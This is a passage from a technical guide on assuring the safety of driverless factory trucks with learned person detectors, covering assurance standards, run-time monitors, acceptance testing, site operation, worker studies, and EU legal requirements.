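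The requirements must cover both the performance of safety-relevant outputs and their robustness to changes in the surroundings. One example from Hawkins and colleagues is to identify any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". A truck maker should instead require a minimum recall at the threshold the truck uses. If accuracy means the share of all pictures that the detector gets right, and the area is empty 95% of the time, a detector that never reports anyone would meet the 0.93 requirement.

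AMLAS also calls for three separate data sets for development, the developers' own tests and verification. The developers must not see the verification set, and the team must log how it kept the set from them. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) adds that this set should contain a disproportionate number of difficult but realistic cases. For a truck, that could mean many pictures of people in dark jackets at the dimmest end of the hall.

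AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the safety requirements it starts from are correct. If people in the example hall often ran, the required 5.5 metres would be too short, and even a flawless AMLAS case would show only that the detector met the wrong requirement. The safety case for the whole truck has to justify that distance.

Developers have used AMLAS for cars, a wildfire alert system and medical software. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating the method through case studies, so the evidence that developers can follow it is stronger than the evidence that it makes their products safer.

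### Borrowing a life cycle from road vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers many of the same topics for cars and adds clauses on development tools and on safety during operation. ISO considers AI too varied and fast-changing for detailed requirements on every product, so the document focuses on helping each project build its own safety argument. Kurzidem and colleagues used its development cycle for their factory detector. A maker of factory trucks can do the same, but has to check each assumption that comes from roads, because factory workers may kneel beside a moving vehicle to fix a conveyor, and people rarely work that close to moving vehicles on roads.

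AI that is not part of the vehicle, such as software for ceiling cameras, is outside the specification's scope. ISO allows developers of such systems to use the specification as a reference if their own field has no guidance.

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) uses a road-sign detector as its example. The car must detect a stop sign on its path in 95% of frames taken within 80 metres of the sign, and place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Hawkins combines these requirements and a limit on false detections into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90, and notes that the developer has to justify the conversion. Justifying it would be hard for a factory truck, because a detector with perfect average precision can still miss people at the confidence threshold the truck uses.

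The example also shows how quickly a data requirement can outgrow the data. Hawkins asks for images of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The listed settings give

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

The collection has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, which is fewer than one image per combination for each kind. Some combinations are impossible, and the example uses synthetic images to make up for a shortage of heavy-rain images. A truck maker with a long list of garments, postures and light levels would face the same shortage, and should state how much of its evidence comes from synthetic images of people.

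Certificates for ISO/PAS 8800 now exist, but buyers need to check what they cover. TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first in August, for the management processes of a Dongfeng Motor research and development centre. Such a certificate is evidence that a company has a suitable way of working, but it does not give the miss rate of any detector.

### AI-FSM and the draft ISO/IEC series

*AI-FSM* (2024), from the EU-funded research project SAFEXPLAIN, is an annex to a company's existing functional safety management. The project aims to develop machine-learning software by the same principles as other safety software, according to its page on the EU's CORDIS site, *SAFE AND EXPLAINABLE CRITICAL EMBEDDED SYSTEMS BASED ON AI*. AI-FSM extends the V-model, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and then test each level on the way back up. Truck makers already use such a process for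 their safety controllers, so AI-FSM may be the easiest of these methods for them to adopt. But it is a research result, and an assessor doesn't have to accept it.

ISO and IEC are preparing a more authoritative document, the TS 22440 series, to succeed the technical report TR 5469. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it in three parts:

- Part 1 sets requirements for using AI in safety functions, for guarding AI with conventional safety functions and for developing safety functions with AI. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* page on the German adoption project states that developers should use it together with the functional safety standards that apply to their product.
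- Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, it includes details on machine learning and on how security threats can affect safety.
- Part 3 contains examples.

ISO/IEC registered part 1 as a project in May 2024. The comment period on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, and the project listing still showed that stage in late May. Committees can change a text considerably after this stage, so a maker should check the current status before basing a safety case on it. Part 1 matters most for trucks because it is meant to contain the requirements that TR 5469 lacks.

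### Monitors that check the detector while it runs

A run-time monitor is a program or device that checks for signs that the detector may be wrong and makes the truck do something safer. The detector's own scores are not enough for this because a neural network can be wrong with high confidence, as Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*. They also consider simplicity a key feature of a monitor because it helps make it highly reliable.

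The table lists illustrative monitors for the example truck. The usual fallback is to limit the truck to 0.5 metres per second, the speed at which it no longer needs the detector to protect a pedestrian.

| Monitor | Sign of trouble | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar input | The pictures differ from the training images | Slow to 0.5 m/s until they look familiar again |
| Disagreement between sensors | The scanner measures something moving where the detector reports nobody | Slow to 0.5 m/s and save the pictures |
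| Implausible tracks | A person vanishes in the middle of an open aisle | Assume the person is still there and pass slowly |
| Sensor health | Pictures are frozen, late, dark or blurred | Slow to 0.5 m/s and call maintenance if it continues |

Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that hands control back to its driver when the light gets too dim for its pedestrian detector. A driverless truck has nobody to hand over to, so its fallback has to be safe without human help.

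Ferreira and colleagues stress that unfamiliar data can be harmless and familiar data can be dangerous. A new poster on the wall could set off a monitor that checks for unfamiliar input, even though the detector is working perfectly. A mechanic kneeling in a well-known aisle changes only a small part of the image, so the monitor might not react even if the detector misses the mechanic. The researchers recommend judging monitors by how many of the detector's errors they catch rather than by how well they recognise unfamiliar data.

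The choice of second sensor also depends on the cause of the change. A second camera may help if dust on the lens makes the pictures noisy, but if people have put on winter coats that are missing from the training images, it records the same coats. A laser scanner is more useful in that case because it doesn't depend on recognising clothing.

Track checks work only if the detector has found the person at least once. People don't vanish, so if the detector then misses someone for a few frames, the software can safely assume the person is still there. But a person the detector never finds has no track, so the checks raise no alarm.

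A monitor set to catch most errors can raise many false alarms. The monitoring program TRIM, set to catch 95% of failures, had a false alarm rate of 77%. If a truck's monitor wrongly raised an alarm during 77% of normal driving, the truck would spend most of its shift at the fallback speed. A less sensitive setting would produce fewer false alarms but miss more errors. TRIM's result comes from a different task, so a truck maker has to test its own monitor.

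Even a much better monitor would raise mostly false alarms, because misses are rare. Suppose a truck has 6,000 encounters in 100 hours and its detector fails in 1% of them. The monitor catches 80% of the failures and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other encounters:

- The detector fails 60 times, and the monitor catches 48 of these failures.
- The monitor gives about 297 false alarms, or six out of every seven alarms.

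If each false alarm makes the truck drive slowly for 7 seconds, it loses about 35 minutes in 100 hours, a small delay in exchange for removing four fifths of the failures. If somebody had to walk over and reset the truck after every alarm, they would do it more than three times an hour. That would recreate the routine that led to the death at the Washington bottling plant, so monitors should slow the truck automatically wherever that is safe.

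The 80% in this example would also need evidence, which is hard to collect when the detector is good. If a detector passes 300 staged encounters without a failure, there are no failures on which to test the monitor. The maker could instead use misses by earlier versions of the detector, or a deliberately difficult collection such as the Fraunhofer test set with its 1,897 missed people.

### How an assessor can find the weak points

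IET's *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, from the British engineering institution, suggests asking whether the developer chose a suitable type of algorithm, whether anyone can explain its output, and whether it helps to identify failures. An assessor of a driverless truck also needs answers to more specific questions:

- Who chose the test cases, and did the developers see them beforehand?
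- How many people did the detector miss in each condition, and how long did each run of misses last?
- Which results come from this version of the model, running on the truck's own computer?
- Which known failures are outside the stated conditions, and what prevents them on site?
- Does the site's speed limit depend on the detector, even though the maker calls it an extra?

High test scores mean little if the test data resemble the training data. If a developer films a hall for a day and splits the frames at random, a test frame may show the same person in the same jacket as a training frame taken a tenth of a second earlier. The developer should keep whole days, people and halls out of training and use them for testing. An assessor can ask for results from a hall that the developer had never filmed before the test.

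Developers can also define the operating conditions to exclude failures they already know about. Suppose the detector misses kneeling people, and the next draft of the safety case covers only "upright adults". This change improves the score without improving the detector. The exclusion is legitimate if the site can keep kneeling people away from moving trucks, or if another safeguard protects them. AMLAS requires developers to monitor the most important assumptions while the system is in use. A light meter can check an assumption about lighting, but checking that nobody is kneeling takes a person or another detector.

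Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector with 80% accuracy that compensates for errors by taking the majority result from a series of frames. If 80% is the chance of finding a person in each frame, and the frames are independent, a majority vote over nine frames misses about 2% of people. If the detector instead misses the same fifth of people in every frame, the vote still misses 20%. A safety case that uses the 2% figure needs recordings of whole encounters to support it.

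### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Critics object that the team writing a safety case has a product to sell, so it knows the conclusion it needs before it starts. It may look for evidence that the product is safe and explain away the rest, and a neat diagram of claims can then make limited evidence look complete.

One step in the road-sign example is the kind that worries these critics. Hawkins requires images that represent the vehicle's own camera. The images came from a different camera, and the justification for using them is that this camera has comparable performance and identical resolution. That may be right, but someone trying to disprove the claim would have filmed the same signs with both cameras and compared the detector's results.

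Defenders can reply that a written case exposes this reasoning to criticism, whereas a certificate or a total of test hours hides it. They can also make criticism part of writing the case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes templates for "argument defeaters", reasons a claim might be false, and its developers held two workshops on them with outside experts. For the example truck, one defeater is that testers walk differently from staff. The maker has to answer it with evidence, such as the scanner's records from real work, or leave it in the case as an open doubt.

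This reply is convincing only if the critics are independent and can delay the release. A defeater adds little if the author both writes it and quickly dismisses it. Letting the assessor choose 30 of the 300 encounters in each condition on the day of the test would help more, even where the law doesn't require an outside assessor.

### What to test again after a model update

Retraining can change every value in a network, so a new version may miss people whom the old one found. Suppose the old version misses 10 of 1,000 people and the new one misses 8, but 5 of those 8 are wearing a rain jacket that never caused a miss before. The new version misses fewer people overall but makes the truck more dangerous on wet days. Developers therefore need to compare the versions under each condition and examine each new miss.

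AMLAS requires developers to repeat its deployment stage for every update. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment. How much else the maker must repeat depends on the change, as in these illustrative cases for the example truck.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained network | Data checks, tests in every condition, monitor tests and timing |
| New threshold | Misses and false alarms in every condition |
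| New camera or mounting height | Everything from the data checks onwards |
| New computer or compressed network | Tests in every condition and timing, on the new computer |
| New workwear | Data checks and tests with the new garments |
| Higher speed or heavier load | The stopping calculation, then every test that depends on the 5.5-metre distance |

A compressed network needs new tests even if nobody has retrained it. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the network's values less precisely. They propose repeating the verification on that computer.

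Replaying recordings of the 1,800 staged encounters would make much of this retesting cheap. But the recordings become a weaker test each time the developers study the failures and retrain the detector to fix them. After several rounds, the detector may pass because the developers have tuned it to those encounters. The separate test team should keep some recordings secret from the developers and add new ones for every update. It also needs to run some live encounters, because a replay can't show whether the truck slows down in time.

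The monitors also need to be tested again after the detector is retrained. A monitor that checks for unfamiliar input compares pictures with the training images, so retraining may change which pictures it accepts. If the retrained detector makes different mistakes, the earlier estimate of how many the monitor catches no longer applies.

An update is also a good time to review the hazard list. Paterson and colleagues describe a tool for diagnosing prostate cancer whose deployment revealed a hazard its designers had missed. The tool could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the tissue, so the team reassessed its original hazard analysis. On a factory floor, workers who learn that trucks slow down for them might start stepping out to make the trucks give way. The maker would then have to test the detector with people who appear much closer than 7 metres, or the site would have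 to stop workers from stepping out.

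## Preparing the site and keeping it safe in operation

A safety case for a driverless truck depends on assumptions about the site, such as how much grip the floor has and where people kneel. The site operator has to make those assumptions true before the first truck runs, and the assumptions have to stay true after somebody moves a rack or a new cleaning firm arrives.

### Why a certified truck does not make a certified site

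A maker's certificate covers a truck with a given load, speed and floor, but not a rack that the site has bolted down 30 cm from the route. ISO states in the truck standard that the condition of the operating zone has a significant effect on safety. *Personen-/Objektdetektion, Warnung in Gefahrenbereichen* (2026), a guide to detection systems for industrial trucks from the German industry network Netzwerk Baumaschinen NRMM CV, warns employers not to confuse their own workplace risk assessment with the maker's. In addition to the maker's assessment of the machine, the employer assesses its use among particular people in a particular building.

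Ed Mullen, then a sales executive at MiR, described in The Robot Report how the maker and then the integrator each hand over a list of the risks they could not remove. A buyer should ask for both lists before signing, because the site will have to manage every risk on them. In custom-built systems, the duties of makers and operators overlap, and Technische Logistik (2020) reports that TÜV SÜD advises each to learn the other's requirements.

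### Surveying the traffic and separating it

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells employers to watch vehicles and pedestrians over a reasonable period before they assess the risks. A survey limited to one morning would miss cleaners who work at night. HSE's *A guide to workplace transport safety* (2014) mentions loading and waste collection among the movements to include.

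Counts at each crossing show where separation would help most. If people and trucks arrive at random, then

encounters per hour = people per hour × trucks per hour × seconds per truck ÷ 3,600,

where the seconds are the time a truck takes to approach and clear the crossing. As an illustrative calculation, 60 people, 20 trucks and 6 seconds give 2 encounters an hour. At a shift change, when people cross at a rate of 600 an hour, the figure is 20. HSE's *Separating pedestrians and vehicles* suggests keeping vehicles off a route at such times. A ten-minute hold costs little and works however good the detector is.

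HSE considers entirely separate routes for people and vehicles the most effective protection. It recommends putting footpaths where people would naturally walk, because people are more likely to stay on them. Barriers belong at doors and building corners, where someone could otherwise step straight into a truck's path.

### Zones, clearances and speeds

Where people and trucks have to share an aisle, its width determines which type of zone it can be. For example, a truck carrying a load 1.2 metres wide needs an aisle 2.2 metres wide to leave 0.5 metres on each side. The 2020 truck standard, in a table reproduced by TÜV Rheinland, also specifies more than 0.5 metres between the truck and any fixed object ahead, so that nobody gets crushed at a dead end. According to DGUV, racking aisles often lack 0.5 metres of clearance on both sides because space is short. The simplest solution there is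 to keep people out while trucks are inside.

Half a metre of clearance beside a rack gives workers an escape route, but a waste bin left there can easily block it. The site should paint the strip and check every shift that it is clear.

The planner also has to set speeds for turns. ISO defines a truck's speed as that of the fastest-moving point on the truck or its load. For example, if a truck pivots on the spot at 45 degrees per second and the end of its load is 1.5 metres from the pivot, the end of the load moves at about 1.2 metres per second.

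### Crossings, corners and doors

HSE recommends mirrors at blind bends that a site can't avoid. A mirror helps pedestrians, but a driverless truck's scanner can't use it, so the truck still needs a speed limit there. A guard rail can help more by routing people so that they come into view while the truck still has room to stop.

Warning lights are another option. In MHW Magazine's *Warehouse automation brings fresh safety challenges as collision risks persist* (December 2026), Jim Ryan, whose company sells a corner alarm, argues that people ignore an alarm that sounds every time anything moves. His company's product warns only when it senses movement on both sides of the corner. Some customers report higher productivity because drivers no longer stop at junctions that may be clear. However, a driver who stops only for the light depends on a sensor that may fail.

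Sudden changes in light, such as at the door of a dark warehouse on a bright day, impair drivers' vision and make cameras less effective, according to HSE. Extra lamps just inside the door therefore help both forklift drivers and learned detectors.

Sites need a separate rule for fire doors. The Austrian accident insurer's guide, AUVA's *Fahrerlose Transportsysteme und mobile Roboter* (2023), describes doors that wait about 20 seconds after an alarm so that a truck can drive clear, then close even if something is in the way. If a person or a stray pallet triggers a protective stop in the doorway, the truck may still be there when the door closes. The site should keep the floor on both sides of the door clear, and staff need to know how to push or tow a disabled truck out of an escape route.

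### Rules for manual trucks and visitors

AUVA recommends using the same traffic rules in the fleet's control software and in staff training. At a shared junction, for example, the software can reserve the space for a driverless truck and switch a traffic light to red for forklifts. The light will not help much if drivers have learned that forklifts go first. Where forklifts carry raised loads, AUVA also recommends 3D obstacle detection on the driverless trucks.

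Visitors should report to the site office and learn the rules before they enter. Written rules are not enough for contractors, because they bring ladders and work in places that whoever planned the vehicle routes may never have considered. It is safer to close the route while they are there.

### Acceptance tests

Before normal work begins, the site and the integrator should test the installed system in the worst conditions in which it is allowed to operate. The table gives an example plan.

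| Test | Conditions | What counts as a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Heaviest load, steepest slope and dampest permitted floor | Contact, a shifted load, or less clearance than the engineer calculated |
| Coverage | Targets at the edge of the path, inside a turn and below an overhanging load | The truck or load touches a target |
| Learned detector | Dummies in site workwear, in the dimmest area and against low sun | The detector misses a dummy, even if the scanner stops the truck |
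| Docking | A target beside the station | Muting outside the set area, or a speed above 0.3 m/s while muted |
| Lost signals | An unplugged camera and a dead Wi-Fi access point | The truck continues as if the last message were still true |
| Restart | A target under the forks, outside the scanner's view | The truck or its forks move without a deliberate reset |

Testers should use the standard's cylinders for the scanner and jointed dummies for the detector, with no people in the path. They also have to log the scanner's and the detector's results separately, because otherwise a correct stop by the scanner will hide a miss by the detector.

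The floor test can change the design. If damp concrete cuts the example truck's deceleration from 1.0 to 0.7 m/s², the truck needs 2.1 metres to stop, but its field is only 2.0 metres long. The site then has to lower the speed, lengthen the field or keep the floor dry.

A failed run in an acceptance test calls for a repair and a fresh set of tests, and should not be averaged with successful runs. Acceptance tests are good at finding setup errors such as a scanner mounted too high or a detection field loaded onto the wrong truck, but even 30 runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 10% at 95% confidence.

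AUVA also recommends measuring radio coverage at the start of commissioning, because trucks stop when the signal is too weak. A truck that lost its signal in the middle of a crossing would be stuck there.

### Clearing jams, repairs and restarts

An emergency stop halts the truck, but a colleague who doesn't know why it is standing there can reset it. Anyone who has to reach into or under a truck needs stronger protection. An illustrative procedure is:

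1. Press the emergency stop and have the control room close the route to other trucks.
2. Stay out from under raised forks until a trained person has lowered or propped them.
3. Cut the power and fit a personal lock before reaching in.
4. When the work is finished, walk round the truck to check that nobody is near it.
5. Remove the lock and reset the truck from a place with a view of all of it.

Closing the route protects against a second truck, like the one that broke a mechanic's leg in 2021. A software closure depends on the map and the network, so a physical barrier is a sensible addition.

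Technicians sometimes have to drive a truck by remote control. AUVA notes that personnel detection may be off in this mode, so a key or password must restrict access to it. Other people have to stay clear of the truck.

The site should allow automatic restart only where nobody could be close to the truck but outside the sensors' view. This excludes places where people work under the forks or between the trailers of a tugger train. The 2020 standard permits automatic restart with detection muted only if there is more than 500 mm of clearance on at least one side or ahead and a risk assessment finds the restart acceptable.

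A site should also count its jams. If loose wrap stops trucks five times a shift, fixing the wrapping machine removes five chances per shift for somebody to skip step 3.

### Controlling changes

Sites buy driverless trucks partly because the routes are easy to change. A supervisor at a desk can open a storage area to the trucks without knowing that someone is labelling pallets there, as apparently happened in the 2019 accident. A second person should therefore visit the spot before approving each change. The software should keep the previous version of the map, and temporary changes should expire automatically.

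| Change | What can go wrong | Check before normal running |
|---|---|---|
| Newly freed zone | Trucks deliver to a place where someone works | Walk the area with the people who use it |
| Moved rack or machine | Position errors and new blind corners | Compare the truck's reported position with marks on the floor, and recheck sight lines |
| New type of load | The load sticks out or the truck stops later | Recalculate the field and repeat the stopping test |
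| New wheels or scanner | Wrong speed readings or a misaligned field | Recalibrate and repeat the stopping test |
| Trucks from another maker | Two control systems send trucks to one junction | Test every shared junction |

Many trucks locate themselves by comparing the outlines of walls, pillars and machines with a stored map. If half of the outlines have moved, the truck may misjudge its position, which would also shift every speed limit and forbidden zone tied to that position. AUVA advises marking the features that can't move.

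Fitting new wheels can make a truck's speed reading too low. Suppose technicians calibrated a truck on wheels worn to 95% of their original diameter and then fitted new ones. The truck would travel about 5% faster than its measured speed, and at an indicated 1.5 metres per second it would need about 14 cm more to stop.

Parts also deteriorate on their own. AUVA lists daily checks of brakes, lights and warning devices, weekly inspection and cleaning of the scanners, and a test of the emergency stops every three to four months. A button that fails at a random time between those tests would stay broken for nearly two months on average. Pressing it takes seconds, so weekly tests seem better.

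### How workers react to a passing truck

A driverless truck can keep every required distance and still frighten people. Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*, at the Hamburg plant of the truck maker STILL. The participants were nine men and one woman who worked at the plant in truck assembly or as forklift operators. Four of the ten had significant experience with AGVs.

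Each participant stood still while a converted order-picking truck approached at up to 1.6 metres per second, slowed to 0.8, flashed an amber light and steered around them. The researchers programmed three manoeuvres: an "aggressive" one that passed at the smallest permissible distance, a "calm" one that left generous room, and a "medium" one in between. Participants also went through the same encounters in a virtual reality headset. They squeezed a pressure-sensitive trigger whenever they felt threatened and rated the safety of each run afterwards on a five-point scale.

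| Manoeuvre | Runs with trigger use, real | Runs with trigger use, virtual | Average time pressed, real | Average time pressed, virtual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 75% | 90% | 3.8 s | 6.4 s |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 1.1 s | 1.8 s |
| Calm | 20% | 30% | 0.9 s | 2.4 s |

Participants found the aggressive pass the most threatening in both the real encounters and virtual reality. But in virtual reality they held the trigger longer for the calm manoeuvre than for the medium one, the reverse of the real encounters. Individual reactions varied so much that this difference may be due to chance. Safety ratings averaged 0.7 points lower in virtual reality, where the truck seemed closer and faster. Three people felt less safe there even though they knew nothing could hit them.

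When participants then designed their own manoeuvre, they tended to choose the sideways distance of the medium pass and the early swerve of the calm one. Howey and colleagues report a preferred passing distance of 1.5 to 2 metres. They defined the manoeuvres by distance from the truck's centre, so if this figure is measured the same way, the gap beside a truck 0.8 metres wide would be 1.1 to 1.6 metres. The self-designed runs took place only in virtual reality, so participants may have asked for more room than they would want on a real floor.

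Virtual reality looks useful for rejecting a bad manoeuvre before anyone stands near a truck, but it is not good enough for setting the distance a truck should keep from people. The study tested only ten people, all employees of the company that makes the truck, who may have been biased in its favour. None of them was walking, carrying anything or looking away. Most importantly, the study measured comfort, and a worker may feel safe when too close for the truck to stop in time.

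### Signals, predictability and trust

Howey and colleagues cite earlier user tests which suggest that people judge where a truck is going mainly from its movement, and may ignore its lights and sounds. Their own experiment can't confirm this, because every manoeuvre included the amber light. Still, an early and steady swerve is a reasonable choice, since participants named the start of the manoeuvre and the sideways distance as their main sources of discomfort. Where an aisle is too narrow for that, the truck should probably wait instead of squeezing past.

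DGUV's guide to tugger trains, *Einsatz von Schleppern und Anhängern als Routenzüge* (2020), lists noise from warning signals among the possible causes of mental strain, along with unclear responsibility for faults and fear of losing a job to automation.

The evidence that workers grow to trust the vehicles is weaker still. Mullen recounts that staff at the electronics maker Visteon were sceptical of four AMRs until they saw the vehicles avoid obstacles. The anecdote is plausible, but it comes from a vendor. The idea that trust then makes people careless is conjecture, because neither Mullen nor Howey and colleagues measured how people cross in front of trucks after months of exposure. A site can check by logging how far away the truck is when people step into its path, in the first month and again in the sixth. If the distance shrinks, the stopping calculation needs rechecking. Training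 can also cover this risk, and DGUV calls for instruction at least once a year.

### What to record and when to act

AUVA recommends storing detailed data on each truck and on the control computer for at least seven days, so that investigators can reconstruct accidents and near misses. The data should include times, transport orders, safety events and messages between the truck and the control computer. A week is too short to show a trend, so the site should keep event counts for longer. The triggers in this table are illustrative.

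| Record | What to save | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Place, speed, distance and the worker's account | Review the same day, and close the route if it could recur |
| Emergency stop | Who pressed it and why | Review each one |
| Bypassed or muted sensor | Start, end, place and authorisation | Stop the truck if nobody authorised it |
| Detector disagreement | Pictures and scanner data from a few seconds around the event | Return to the fallback speed if the detector missed a person |
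| Needless stop | Place and object | Find the cause after three at one place in a shift |

For frequent, minor events, site staff need to distinguish a real change from chance variation. If a crossing averages two protective stops a week, six or more would occur by chance in fewer than 2% of weeks, so six in one week justifies a visit to the crossing. A single serious near miss justifies a visit without any statistical test.

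A fall in reported near misses is ambiguous, because people may have stopped reporting. Comparing reports with the trucks' logs helps, and visibly acting on reports encourages people to keep making them. HSE describes a case in which an excavator ran over the leg of a scrapyard worker it had already struck once. The firm fenced off the area only after the second accident. At another site, risk assessments had identified that a lift truck might overturn and had no seat belt, but nobody acted and a driver died. Each recorded near miss or hazard therefore needs a named person responsible for dealing with it and a deadline.

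Worker representatives should take part before the employer makes decisions. In Britain, HSE requires employers to consult staff "in good time". Representatives can walk the routes during the survey, watch the acceptance tests and help review near misses. People who work beside the trucks know where people take shortcuts. Representatives should also be able to have a route closed during an investigation without first proving that it is dangerous.

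### Limits on watching staff

Cameras that detect people can also record who takes long breaks. Netzwerk Baumaschinen NRMM CV says that the systems in its guide capture data anonymously and do not identify anyone. Since 2026 it has preferred the German word for "person detection" over the word for "person recognition", to avoid misunderstanding. The description of data capture as anonymous applies to a detector while it runs, but engineers also save pictures to investigate cases where the detector missed someone. These pictures may show faces, and in a team of six the time and place are enough to identify someone.

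The site can avoid most of this by saving little. As an illustration, 20 events a day with 10 seconds of pictures each come to 200 seconds, or about 0.3% of what one camera records in 16 hours. Management and worker representatives should agree in writing that:

- The pictures serve only to investigate and improve safety, and never to measure performance or attendance.
- Only named people may open them, and each viewing leaves a record.
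- The site deletes them by a fixed date unless an investigation is open.
- Pictures that developers want for training need a separate agreement.

Blurring faces is a further safeguard, but a detector may respond differently to a person whose face is blurred, so developers have to check for this before using the pictures in a test.

One argument for keeping more footage is that investigators may need it. After a lift truck killed a shopper in a British DIY store, investigators seized camera recordings showing that lift trucks had entered public areas several times in the previous six months, although the firm had called the accident an isolated incident. If the recordings had been deleted after a week, much of that evidence would have been lost. But a log of where and when each truck drove would have shown the same pattern without images of anyone, and someone could have checked it before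 the accident.

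## Meeting legal duties in the European Union and the United States

In the European Union, a maker must show that a driverless truck meets safety law before selling it. The United States has no equivalent federal approval, and its main workplace safety duties fall on the employer that uses the trucks. A learned detector complicates the European process because an independent body may have to assess it, and the law is unclear about when this is required.

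### EU rules for autonomous mobile machinery

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Some older summaries, such as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), give 14 January, a date the EU has since corrected.

The Regulation sets general safety requirements and leaves the technical details to standards. If a maker follows a harmonised standard, one the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal for this purpose, the law presumes that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), the Commission was still preparing its first list under the new Regulation in April 2026. Makers should therefore check whether the list includes the edition of ISO 3691-4 they use.

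Under the EU Machinery Regulation, a driverless truck counts as "autonomous mobile machinery" if its essential safety functions work throughout its travel and working area without an operator's constant involvement. Makers can protect people from such a machine by having it run in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or by fitting it with devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby that could create a risk. The risk assessment may call for both.

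Where people and trucks share a floor, the maker has to rely on detection. The Regulation doesn't specify a sensor type or performance level, so it doesn't rule out a learned detector. But a detector that recognises only people is not enough by itself if hitting an object could hurt someone, as happened in Illinois when one AGV ran into another and broke a worker's leg.

The truck must also brake safely with every load, at every speed, and on every floor and slope that the maker allows. A steering failure must not affect safety. The 2020 edition of ISO 3691-4 set no performance level for steering, so a maker can't rely on that edition alone to meet the steering requirement. The instructions must describe the truck's intended travel area, working areas and danger zones, which the site operator can use to plan routes.

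Where relevant, the truck also needs a supervisory function, which lets a person monitor it remotely without watching it all the time. The supervisor may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position and state. These actions are allowed only when the truck's protective devices are working and the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. If the supervisory function is off, the truck must not be able to operate.

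A supervisor in a control room therefore can't restart a truck just because its alarm has cleared. The truck's control system must also keep performing the safety functions whatever the supervisor orders, so a start command must not override a stop made to protect a person. These rules might not have saved the worker at the Washington bottling plant, because that truck restarted by itself.

### When an independent body must assess the detector

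Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves. For some higher-risk products, they need a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to carry out assessments. The Machinery Regulation lists these products in two parts of its Annex I.

A notified body must always assess the products in Part A. Parliament's summary lists six categories, two of which concern machine learning:

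- Safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions.
- Machinery with such a system built in, if nobody has sold the system separately. The notified body then assesses only that system.

If a supplier has already had a detector assessed and sold it separately, the truck maker doesn't need a second assessment just because it has installed the detector.

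Part B includes protective devices that detect people. According to the Machinery Expert Group, makers may assess Part B products themselves only if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Makers of learned detectors would find this condition difficult to meet, because the standard for laser scanners excludes complex classification of objects.

### The dispute over frozen models

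Most makers would train a detector, freeze its weights and then sell it. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a frozen detector belongs in Part A.

On the narrow reading, a frozen model doesn't evolve, because it always gives the same output for the same picture. The Regulation's recitals support this reading to some extent. Recital 55 excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving", and recital 32 refers to risks from an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour during its life.

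Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for a broader reading based on capability, under which a system can count as self-evolving if it was designed to adapt its behaviour through learning, even if all the learning happened before sale. Intertek sells assessment services, so it would benefit if more products needed assessment.

The recitals also give this reading some support. The exclusion in recital 55 covers software that can't learn and is "programmed only to execute certain automated functions". Developers don't program a neural network's rules for recognising a person, so a frozen network fits the first half of that description better than the second. Recital 54 justifies independent assessment partly by these systems' dependence on data and their opacity, both of which remain after a network is frozen.

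The narrow reading fits the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" better, but the broad one fits the reasons for the rule. The recitals don't settle the question, because they help to interpret a law but can't replace its binding articles and annexes. The table shows where the choice of reading matters.

| How the detector reaches the truck | If it counts as self-evolving | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
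| The truck maker builds it in | A notified body assesses the detector | The truck maker assesses the whole truck |
| A supplier sells it separately as a safety component | A notified body assesses the detector | A notified body assesses it unless harmonised standards cover everything relevant |

The dispute therefore matters most for detectors that truck makers build themselves. Under the narrow reading, a maker could sell a truck with a learned stop function without an outside assessment, but a supplier selling the same detector separately would probably need one.

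Guidance may narrow the disagreement. Sheet 00.513 in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets* (2026) covers these two categories, and makers should read it before choosing a route. IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, reports that the Commission plans to publish its guide to the Regulation in the last quarter of 2026. Neither document can change the law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

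If frozen models count as self-evolving, a maker also could not rely on the draft revision of ISO 3691-4 to cover the risks those models create, because the draft excludes hazards from self-evolving models.

### What changed in July 2026

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It places its most detailed safety requirements on "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the product must undergo third-party assessment.

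A learned stop function clearly meets the first condition. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give AI that triggers a safe stop as an example of a safety function. A system can also be a safety component because its failure would endanger people, and the draft counts false negatives as failures. If a detector shrinks the protective field, its maker therefore couldn't avoid the classification by calling it a productivity feature. The Commission published this draft in May, but the definition the EU adopted in July keeps both grounds for classification.

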